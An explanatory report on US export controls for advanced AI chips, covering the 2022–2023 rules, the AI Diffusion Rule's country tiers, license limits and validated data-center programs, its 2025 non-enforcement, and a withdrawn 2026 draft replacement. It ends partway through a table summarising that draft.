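# Replacing the AI Diffusion Rule: Country Tiers, Approved Partners, License Thresholds and Remote Access in US Controls on AI Chips

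## How US export controls on AI chips work

The United States restricts where companies may send the most powerful computer chips that data centers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). A seller must get permission from the US government before shipping these chips to certain countries, or to certain customers in any country. These export controls began in October 2022 with rules aimed at China, and two administrations have since widened, shelved and rewritten them.

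The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and handles license applications. It acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly govern goods with both civilian and military uses, from machine tools to encryption software. The State Department controls most weapons exports. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" throughout because an executive order substituted that term for "artificial intelligence", though it concerns the same chips.

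### What counts as an export

The first question is whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. An item is any commodity, software or technology. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives the agency jurisdiction over everything inside the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. Jurisdiction also covers foreign-made goods if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of their value for most destinations, or more than 10 percent for the most heavily sanctioned ones. An item subject to the EAR needs a license only if another part of the regulations requires one.

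BIS distinguishes exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Sending a server full of American chips from California to a distributor in Germany is an export, and sending it on from Germany to a data center in Poland is a reexport. If the Polish owner later hands it to another operator across town, that is a transfer (in-country), which BIS defines as a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. A new end use counts as a transfer even if the server never moves. At each step, whoever makes the export, reexport or transfer must obtain any required license, whether or not they are American. The EAR also forbid anyone to deal further in an item that was exported without a required license, so a later owner can violate the rules by reselling it.

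Renting out a chip's computing power without moving the chip does not fit easily into any of these definitions. According to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user.

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, and many ship directly from Asia to the customer. US law covers these chips through the foreign direct product rule. The version for advanced AI chips applies to a chip that is on the US control list and is either the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or made in a plant whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself the direct product of US technology or software. In 2022 the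 rule also required the parties to have "knowledge" that the chip was headed for China. It now applies to chips bound for anywhere in the world, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the latest rule's retention of that worldwide scope as a major development.

A listed processor made in Taiwan with American machines is subject to the EAR from the start, even if it never enters the United States. A Taiwanese firm needs a US license to ship it to Shanghai. Whether the firm needs one to ship it to Tokyo depends on the license requirements, not on the foreign direct product rule. BIS (2022), the first of the chip rules, applied a similar rule to 28 Chinese organizations. BIS explained that manufacturers outside the United States make many supercomputer parts with US technology and software, and that ordinary controls on American exports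 would miss those parts.

### Licenses, exceptions and review policies

According to BIS, an export can avoid the EAR's ten general prohibitions with a license, under a license exception, or because no license is required. To find out which applies, an exporter looks up the item's code on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips are under 3A090, and computers and assemblies that contain them are under 4A090. Each entry gives the reasons for control, chiefly "regional stability" for these chips, and these determine which countries an exporter needs a license to ship to.

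A license permits a particular transaction, and the exporter must apply for it. A license exception lets any exporter proceed without applying if the transaction meets its conditions. In 2022, BIS left very few exceptions available for advanced AI chips. They covered servicing and replacing lawfully shipped equipment, deliveries to US government agencies, and certain software updates. A year later, BIS added an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, for less powerful chips and for those not meant for data centers. An exporter using it for China must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping.

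When an exporter applies for a license, the outcome depends largely on the review policy, which BIS announces in advance. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a license unless something in the file weighs against it. A presumption of denial is close to a ban, though the applicant can try to rebut it. Case-by-case review falls between the two and gives the agency the most discretion. A change in review policy can therefore matter as much as a change in the license requirement. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license but had a better chance of getting one.

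BIS sorts countries into lettered and numbered groups, which help determine whether an export needs a license and which license exceptions are available. Group D lists countries of concern by type: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. The 22 countries in D:5 include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Groups A:5 and A:6 list countries that get more favorable treatment. A country can be in both a D group and an A group, so a rule has to specify which one prevails. BIS also revises the groups. In July 2026 it removed the United Arab Emirates from D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, which, according to the law firm Covington, made several more license exceptions available for the country. BIS still kept a license requirement for advanced AI chips going there, with exemptions for approved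 recipients.

### Where a chip goes and whom it is for

One of the two main types of license requirement is a destination control, which depends on the country an item is going to. Under the 2022 rule, an exporter needed a license to ship a 3A090 chip to China, whether the buyer was a weapons laboratory or a hospital.

An end-use control depends on what an item will be used for, or for whom. The same 2022 rule contained one for supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems able to perform at least 100 million billion high-precision calculations per second within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. For example, a company needs a license to sell listed processors to a board maker, even in a country where such processors otherwise need none, if it knows that the boards will end up in a supercomputer in China. No license exception is available. BIS expected the new destination-based requirements for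 chips and computers to produce about 1,600 additional applications a year, and the supercomputer control to produce five. Sellers, rather than the licensing office, bear much of the burden of an end-use control because they have to find out what their customers intend.

Other controls apply to specific parties. The Entity List names organizations that BIS and other departments regard as acting against US security or foreign policy interests, and shipments to them need a license even where shipments to other buyers may not. BIS can also notify a company in writing that specific sales require a license. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* recounts that BIS did this with Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022, some weeks before the general rule came out.

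Since the rules of October 2023, exporters of advanced AI chips have needed a license whenever the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, no matter where the recipient operates. BIS uses this headquarters test to cover foreign subsidiaries, which lists of countries or names handle poorly. For example, an Irish-owned company could buy servers for Dublin without a license, but the Irish subsidiary of a Shenzhen company could not.

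BIS left "headquartered" undefined in 2023 and asked the public for suggestions. A legal briefing on Mondaq called this gap critically important. On 31 May 2026, BIS was still issuing guidance on how the headquarters requirement fitted the text of the EAR. It remained disputed whether the phrase "for an entity" extended the requirement to a Chinese company that only rents the chips.

End-use controls and the headquarters test would be easy to evade if they applied only to sellers who were certain of the facts. The EAR therefore define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is so or will be so, as well as positive knowledge. BIS infers such awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. For example, a distributor may legally have "knowledge" of where chips are going if it notices that a new customer has no data center,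 no website and a forwarding address in Hong Kong, and decides not to ask questions. In 2023 BIS added five "red flags" to its published guidance, which are warning signs that should prompt an exporter to inquire.

On 28 July 2025 the Justice Department and BIS announced a $140 million resolution with a supplier of chip-design software over exports to China, in which the company agreed to plead guilty and settle with BIS. According to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), the BIS settlement rested on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, and escalated the agency's use of the full definition of knowledge. The case concerned software, but the same definition applies to AI chips.

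### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

The 2022 rule created entries 3A090 and 4A090, required a license to send the listed items to China, and set a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS put the rule into force within two weeks without first seeking public comment. It later defended the speed by saying that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

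BIS argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, run autonomous military systems and monitor its own citizens. The same processors also serve ordinary commercial purposes, so a list of forbidden products would have to include nearly everything that runs on them. Screening customers looked no easier. In the part of the 2022 rule that deals with Americans who assist Chinese chipmakers, BIS pointed to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, which makes it hard to tell which items are meant for a restricted use. Limiting chip performance avoids having to guess the buyer's intentions, but its main drawback is that it also restricts a great deal of harmless use.

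The original 2022 entry covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which left out some very fast processors with slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped that criterion and based the new thresholds mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do.

The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement for chips from China and Macau to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. BIS cited the risk of diversion, in which chips exported lawfully to a third country move on to China without the license that a direct sale would have needed. The Mondaq briefing counted 24 countries in D:1 and D:4 in addition to the 22 in D:5. Israel and Cyprus were exempt because both are in A:6. BIS presumed approval for applications to export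 to countries outside Macau and D:5, the group that includes China. If the headquarters test pointed back to Macau or a D:5 country, it presumed denial instead. For most buyers in the added countries, the license requirement mainly let BIS see who was ordering what, rather than blocking sales.

BIS has been pursuing three aims that conflict with one another. Its first priority is to deny China's military and security services the computing power for advanced weapons and surveillance. It also wants American companies to keep selling, both because the 2018 act treats technological leadership as part of national security and because foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, may fill any gap the controls leave, a concern that one member of Congress relayed from a constituent in comments on the 2022 rule. Finally, it needs allied governments to cooperate, since several of them host companies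 that could undercut a purely American control. The EAR therefore waive one of their strictest claims over foreign-made chipmaking machines when the exporting country controls the same machines itself, as Japan has done since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024.

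## What the AI Diffusion Rule set up

The AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Earlier chip rules tried to keep even small numbers of advanced AI chips away from China and other arms-embargoed countries, while this rule covered large numbers of chips going almost anywhere else. BIS wanted to influence where companies built clusters large enough to train the most capable AI models, which take thousands of linked chips. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so companies never had to follow most of it.

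### The reasoning behind the rule

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, and in early 2025 developers were increasing that scale several-fold each year. BIS reasoned that if a government can influence where the largest clusters are built, it can also influence who trains frontier models, the most capable models of their time. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion in every foreign country, including allies with good export controls, and thought the risk was greatest for frontier models.

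BIS also had reasons to let some AI development happen abroad. Foreign companies might find beneficial uses for AI that American ones would miss. American developers might need to build large clusters abroad, and might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well. BIS therefore tried to steer the largest clusters to the United States and its close partners while letting other countries build smaller ones. It offered bigger allowances to companies that adopted American security standards. The rule put no new restrictions on using finished models over the internet. BIS expected the rule to slow the spread of each generation of models around the world, giving people time to study the risks first.

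Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would "help build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world", as quoted in Fox Business's *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. The policy depended on computing power remaining a good guide to what a model can do, and BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge. It also depended on buyers having no good alternative to chips under US jurisdiction.

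### A license for every destination

BIS began by requiring a license to send the stronger class of 3A090 chips, and computers containing them, to any country. This class includes chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is high enough. Weaker listed chips still needed a license only for the countries the 2023 rule covered. To match the worldwide requirement, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips bound for any country.

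BIS then allowed many transactions under license exceptions. Private companies could receive chips for development, manufacturing or storage if they kept an inventory and did not use the chips to train models. Another exception let chips not designed or marketed for data centers go to nearly every country. Neither exception covered Macau, the D:5 countries or companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places.

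In a statement on 13 January, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, complained that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". The license requirement did cover the fastest gaming cards, which exceed the TPP threshold, but sellers could have shipped them to almost any country without a license because their makers do not design or market them for data centers. The complaint is stronger for data center chips, which hospitals and universities also use for ordinary work.

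Finkle also objected that BIS had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and without proper legislative review. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS the power to write such rules and exempts them from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first. BIS invited comments after publication, and its Federal Register record (2025) shows 67 on the docket. New chip exports began counting against the rule's limits in January. The procedure was lawful, but the governments and companies most affected had no public opportunity to contest the country groups and limits before BIS set them.

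Nvidia's broadest claim was that the rule would do nothing for American security. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where ordinary sales needed no license. The 2023 headquarters test already covered those subsidiaries, but it relied on sellers to recognize them. A worldwide license requirement would have shown BIS who was buying large quantities and where the chips were going. That is a real security benefit, but BIS did not estimate how many chips had been diverted, so it is hard to say whether the benefit justified requiring licenses worldwide.

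### Three groups of countries

BIS placed the United States in the most favored group with 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It chose partners whose governments had taken measures to prevent diversion and whose local conditions encouraged firms to use advanced AI in ways that served security interests shared with the United States.

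A company in a partner country could buy any number of chips without a license if its headquarters and ultimate parent were also in partner countries. It had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside those countries without permission from BIS. The seller had to file the certificate with BIS only if the buyer received a total of 253 million TPP. The exception did not cover a Polish company's data center in Germany, because Poland was not a partner country.

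BIS kept the existing presumption of denial for Macau, the D:5 countries and restricted companies anywhere. The rule also required exporters using the older notification procedure for weaker chips to tell BIS more, including whether the chips would join a cluster and how much computing power the finished cluster would have.

Every other country fell into the middle group, including India, Israel, Switzerland, most of Africa and Latin America, and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) reports that members of the Parliament objected to the division as a challenge to the EU's single market. The European Commission also objected, arguing that Washington should see the EU as an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025).

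The single market objection was sound in practice. Goods normally move freely between Germany and Poland, but a German company that had bought servers under the partner exception could not have moved them to its Polish site without authorization. BIS did not explain why Portugal was a greater risk than Spain, or argue that the risk of diversion could differ among EU members because national authorities enforce export controls.

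Poland reacted strongly because it regards itself as one of America's closest allies. President Andrzej Duda complained that the United States had not placed Poland among its most trusted countries, according to a translation by Small Wars Journal. The Polish embassy in Washington asked for the reasoning behind the classification, the Polish Press Agency (PAP) reported in *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. The Polish Foreign Ministry received the American ambassador on the day the rule was published, and the United States agreed to further consultations, according to the ministry's *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski's meeting* (2025).

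Switzerland also lobbied for a change. The news service Swissinfo reported that the Swiss government had hired a Washington lobbying firm, and that Economics Minister Guy Parmelin was in contact with Washington and would try to overturn the decision, which had dismayed the country's federal technology institutes.

BIS could tell these governments that the partner list was based on safeguards against diversion, not friendship. But it published only its two general tests and no assessment of any country, so a government that wanted to join the list could not tell from the rule what it had to improve. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) found the basis for the list unclear and called the omission of Israel, Switzerland and many EU members questionable.

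### How a middle-group country could get chips

BIS measured most of its limits in aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Buyers in the middle group had four main ways to get data center chips.

| Route | Limit | Counted against the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year | No |
| Individual license | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027 | Yes |
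| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7 percent of the company's total computing power in any one middle-group country, and 25 percent in all of them together | No |

According to White House figures reported by Notes from Poland, the low-volume limit came to about 1,700 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that run most AI systems. The country allocation was about 50,000 GPUs, and the national program's limit was about 320,000.

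Under the low-volume exception, the buyer certified that the order would not take it over its annual limit, and the seller sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. Sellers also had to give BIS advance notice of shipments of 3.2 million TPP and sell directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. BIS treated companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer, so a group could not raise its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. PISM asked whether anything would stop someone from setting up fictitious companies to place many small orders. Checking for a shared parent would not catch front companies with separate owners on paper, so BIS would have had to detect them from the certificates or from red flags that sellers noticed.

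For larger orders, the supplier needed a license, and BIS would presume approval until the country reached its allocation. After that it would deny applications. BIS required a purchase order with each application to make it harder for companies to reserve part of the allocation for sales that might never happen. Licenses would generally last one year instead of the usual four. BIS planned to publish how much of each allocation it had licensed, so buyers could see how much was left.

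A government could as much as double its country's allocation, to 1.58 billion TPP, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. Notes from Poland listed export controls, clean energy and technology security as the policies governments would have to align on. BIS created a list for countries that had given such assurances, but it was empty when published.

The limits would not have constrained Poland in the short term. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister for digital affairs, told Polish radio that the country was using less than 10 percent of its new limit. He said the limit would not halt AI development in 2025 or 2026 but would become a problem in the long term. PISM put the number of advanced GPUs in Poland at about 5,000. BIS did not count chips exported before 2025 against the allocation, so Poland had even more room than these figures suggest.

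The long-term complaint is harder to answer because BIS intended the effect. PISM judged that 50,000 GPUs would not be enough for private companies in Poland to create leading models, and BIS itself said the allocation would let middle-group buyers develop any model short of the frontier. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the message to be that these countries should forget about building their own superintelligence. A Polish developer with such ambitions could apply to the national program, but BIS set even that program's limits about a year behind the largest clusters.

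BIS gave every middle-group country the same default allocation, so India would have received no more than Malta. The amount was generous for a small country but tiny for India. India's main way around the limit would have been to host several companies with national status, since each had its own allowance, but its AI capacity would then have depended on how quickly BIS approved particular companies. The uniform allocation was simple to administer and spared BIS from ranking countries within the group, but it had little to do with how much computing power a country needed or its diversion risk.

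The Swiss technology policy group CH++ argued in *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential* that cloud providers, research institutions, banks, drug companies and start-ups would all compete for the same limited country allocation. But the allocation did not cover purchases under the low-volume exception or chips for validated end users. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company that stops using up its host country's share once it gains national validated end user status. Thirty Swiss buyers using their full low-volume limit would have received more computing power in one year than the country's three-year allocation. The competition CH++ described would therefore have mainly affected buyers that were too large for the exception and could not win validated status.

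Industry experts in Poland warned that the limits could push countries toward Chinese suppliers, as Polskie Radio reported in *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). Countries using a small fraction of their allocation had little immediate reason to switch. The warning is more plausible for later years, because BIS had set no allocations beyond 2027 and governments plan data centers further ahead than that.

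### Approved data centers

The validated end user programs let BIS approve a data center owner once, so suppliers did not need a license for each shipment. BIS had opened such a program for data centers in October 2024. The new rule split that program in two, based on where the applicant was headquartered.

Companies from the United States and partner countries could apply for universal status, and BIS was to decide complete applications within 30 days. One approval covered data centers anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, though BIS wanted 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. In return, a company had to keep at least 75 percent of its computing power in the United States and partner countries, and American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. No more than 7 percent could be in any one middle-group country, so a company needed sites in at least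 four of them to use all of the remaining 25 percent.

These percentages applied to all the chips a company owned, including those of its parents and subsidiaries, so they favored large companies. A cloud provider with 12 billion TPP worldwide could have installed 840 million in Poland, more than Poland's whole default allocation, without using any of that allocation. A provider one-tenth the size could have installed only 84 million. Smaller American and European cloud companies, and any company planning to build mainly in the middle group, would have reached the limits first.

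Technology companies that use the chips were as unhappy as chipmakers, according to *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025). Trade groups also criticized the rule, Virtualization Review reported in *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025). PISM expected the percentage limits to hold back construction in the middle group by the leading companies of partner countries. This would have happened whenever demand there grew faster than at home, since a company at its limit had to add three chips in the favored group for every one it added outside. But universal status was also a concession, because without it a company building in Poland needed licenses, and its chips counted against Poland's allocation.

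Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs raised a related concern, Swissinfo reported. It pointed out that American companies such as Google run research centers in Switzerland that make heavy use of advanced chips. The partner exception would not have covered those centers, because Switzerland was not a partner country. Google could have supplied its centers there through universal status, within the 7 percent limit for Switzerland.

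National status was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, but a company needed a separate approval for each country it wanted to operate in. BIS raised the limit each quarter until the end of 2026 and then set one figure for 2027. It kept each limit about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. By 2027 one holder could own more than six times the default allocation of its host country.

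The rule was inconsistent on whether national status required an agreement between governments. In one place, BIS wrote that it "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a company. Elsewhere, it listed a government-to-government arrangement as a condition of eligibility and said it could revoke a company's status if either government ended the arrangement. An Indian or Swiss company therefore could not tell from the rule whether a good application was enough or whether its government had to negotiate an arrangement first.

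Both programs required data centers to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for commercial cloud services that handle its unclassified data, and to have an accredited outside assessor certify this every year. BIS prohibited windows in server core areas and required either 24-hour roving guards or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Owners had to screen staff with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. They also had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from restricted companies. BIS gave holders until 15 January 2026 to meet the main standards for data centers, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel.

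Holders had to report twice a year the number and types of their chips at each facility, including chips they had lost, resold or moved. National holders also had to list their customers and, when they applied, explain how they would prove that chips had stayed in the approved country. One method BIS suggested was measuring how quickly the chips exchange signals with nearby secure servers. Holders had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit their records and facilities. BIS could revoke the status of a company that broke the conditions.

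CH++ considered these requirements too hard for many Swiss organizations, and it was probably right about universities and start-ups. But BIS set no comparable security standards for purchases under the low-volume exception, so the burden fell on organizations seeking well over 1,700 advanced GPUs a year, whose clusters are also the most valuable targets for theft. It is less clear that a middle-group company needed every measure BIS demanded, since a company in a partner country could buy any number of chips without meeting these standards.

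### Model weights and rented computing power

The AI Diffusion Rule also created the first US export control on AI models themselves. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they largely determine its output. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards more easily. BIS thought a single leak could be impossible to contain because weights are so easy to copy. The new control, entry 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations.

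BIS required a license to send such weights to any country. It presumed denial for companies headquartered outside the United States and the partner countries. Companies from those countries could use an exception to store weights anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, provided the facility met the main security standards for validated end users. The control also covered foreign developers that trained such models on listed chips subject to the EAR, so a model trained in the Gulf on American-designed chips could have needed a US license to be exported.

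BIS did not control open models, whose weights anyone can download. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. Developers could do limited further training on an open model without bringing it under the control. BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open model, since an adversary would have no reason to steal them. The control would therefore have narrowed as open models, including Chinese ones, improved.

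Through its controls on model weights, BIS also restricted some rented computing power. It attached conditions to the chips that cloud companies bought, rather than treating chip rental as an export. A buyer using the partner exception promised not to rent chips to any company located or headquartered outside the favored group for training a model above the threshold. Validated end users accepted a similar ban, and could not train such models outside the favored group even for themselves, unless BIS authorized it.

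BIS also added a red flag to its published guidance for cloud providers in the United States, which did not need to import their chips. Suppose an American provider trains a model in the United States for the US subsidiary of an Indian company, and the model is above the threshold. The subsidiary may then send the weights to its parent, an export that would need a license. BIS advised the provider to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked aiding a violation.

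Most rentals fell outside these conditions, so customers could still rent chips to train models below the threshold or to run finished ones. BIS wrote that it would prohibit validated end users from renting out chips to run models only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

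## From non-enforcement to repeal, May 2025 to November 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the EAR, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed most of it. In the meantime, the Commerce Department drafted a replacement and then withdrew it.

### The announcement of 13 May 2025

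To remove a regulation, an agency normally has to publish another one. By 7 May BIS had sent a notice rescinding the rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews important rules before publication, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025). But it did not publish a repeal that spring. Instead Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Such an instruction takes effect at once, without public comment, but a later official can reverse it just as easily.

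BIS gave two main reasons for rescinding the rule in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, and that it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a regulation to formalize the repeal and a replacement rule, but gave no date for either.

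The complaints from Poland, Switzerland and the European Commission support the diplomatic argument. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, the Commission welcomed the decision and said EU countries should be able to buy advanced AI chips without limits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told a Senate hearing the week before that the rule signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. The argument about innovation is harder to assess because BIS did not estimate the cost and companies did not yet have to meet most of the requirements.

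Buyers and sellers did not know what the promised replacement would look like. The law firm Jenner & Block outlined several possibilities in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*: stricter worldwide licensing without tiers, targeted controls on smuggling hotspots such as Southeast Asia, or direct deals with individual governments. The administration later tried all three, making deals with the Gulf states, drafting a worldwide licensing system in early 2026, and settling on targeted controls in November 2026.

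### The law that exporters followed

The text of the regulations hardly reflected the announcement. As of its update check on 26 August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, still carried the AI Diffusion Rule's instructions for license applicants, which required them to calculate the computing power going to each country that had an allocation. It also still carried the rule that a universal validated end user could keep no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the United States and its partners.

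In practice, exporters followed the law as it stood before January 2025. The earlier chip controls all remained in effect, as National Law Review's *BIS Issues Four Key Updates on Advanced Computing and AI Export Controls* (2025) advised. Exporters needed licenses for about 40 countries, and for restricted companies anywhere in the world, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Protected by Kessler's instruction to his staff, a supplier could therefore sell thousands of advanced GPUs to a Brazilian company without a license, although the written regulations required one.

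Kessler's instruction also left it unclear whether BIS would still assert jurisdiction over a chip made in Taiwan and sold to Brazil. The AI Diffusion Rule had extended the foreign direct product rule to chips bound for any country, and the instruction covered the whole AI Diffusion Rule. This mattered little to most sellers while such a sale needed no license in practice, but it became important once BIS wanted to control what happened to those chips later.

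The headquarters test of October 2023 stayed in force throughout. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance on companies with Chinese parents and on how the requirement fitted the text of the EAR. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a license to buy servers, but even after the guidance, lawyers disagreed about whether servers owned by a Malaysian company were "for" a Chinese customer who only rented them.

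BIS also changed the rules for particular destinations while the worldwide system was on hold. After President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, BIS made such sales subject to case-by-case review. Under the conditions listed in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the exports must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. In July 2026, BIS gave an exemption to approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates. This followed a May 2025 agreement in which the Emirates promised matching investments in American data centers.

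### Guidance in place of a rule

On the day it announced non-enforcement, BIS issued three guidance documents. Guidance explains how an agency reads its existing regulations without adding new ones. It can still change what companies do, because a company that ignores a published warning finds it harder to deny that it had "knowledge". WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) cautioned that the guidance made AI-related exports riskier even as BIS dropped the larger rule.

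One document dealt with training AI models for companies from China and other D:5 countries. It applied the EAR's "catch-all" controls, which can require a license for an otherwise unrestricted transaction if someone involved knows that it will support weapons of mass destruction or certain military intelligence users. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a chip seller might need a license if the buyer would use the chips to train a model for a company from a D:5 country. A data center might need one for chips it already owned, because a new end use counts as an in-country transfer. Americans might need one to provide services or other support for the training.

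All of this depended on knowledge that the finished model would serve one of those weapons or intelligence purposes. Under this guidance, a data center in Malaysia would not have needed a license to rent GPUs to a Chinese retailer training a shopping assistant. Few customers would announce a military purpose, so the control depended heavily on what a provider could infer. BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that might support such uses, even if they had broken no rule.

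Law firms differed over how much of the policy statement was new. National Law Review described it as announcing new end-use controls, while Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* described it as restating controls BIS already had. The second reading is more convincing because the catch-all provisions were already in the EAR and BIS had not changed any regulation. The guidance showed that BIS was willing to apply those provisions to AI training, but it did not restrict ordinary commercial rentals.

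In a second document, on smuggling, BIS listed new red flags and advised exporters to look closely at new customers and at companies that rent out computing power, especially outside a group of close US allies. National Law Review's examples of suspicious signs include unusual buying patterns, odd technical requests and inconsistent information about the end user. BIS also suggested information and written assurances that sellers could request, and a customer's refusal to provide them might itself be a red flag. The guidance directed particular attention to data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

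The remaining document concerned Chinese chips, in particular Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS presumed that their makers had violated US export controls, because the chips were probably designed with American software or made with American equipment without the necessary licenses. Under General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which bars dealings in items that someone has exported or is about to export illegally, anyone buying or using such a chip risked a violation. BIS told companies to confirm with the supplier that the chips had the necessary authorizations. It promised not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

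Chipmakers and foreign governments had warned that the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on American chips would push countries toward Chinese ones. The Huawei guidance partly addressed this concern by making the main Chinese alternative legally risky while BIS removed the limits. It would be less of a deterrent to buyers, including governments, that had no business in the United States and did not need American technology.

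### The draft of early 2026

No replacement appeared in 2025. On 26 February 2026 OIRA's website listed a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" as under review. The Commerce Department had sent the draft to other agencies for comment. On 13 March the site showed that the department had withdrawn it. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the notice gave no details beyond the end of the review and the withdrawal.

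The government never published the draft, and what is known of its contents comes from press reports. The Reuters journalist Karen Freifeld described conditions from a document that the news agency had seen in early March. The technology site Tom's Hardware gave further detail in Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The two accounts suggest a system based on the size of the order:

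| Size of order | Reported condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | Faster approval with limited regulatory obstacles | Tom's Hardware |
| Medium-sized installations | Pre-authorization before applying for a license, disclosure of business activities, on-site inspections by US authorities | Tom's Hardware |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government | Freifeld |
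| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in US data centers or security guarantees | Freifeld |

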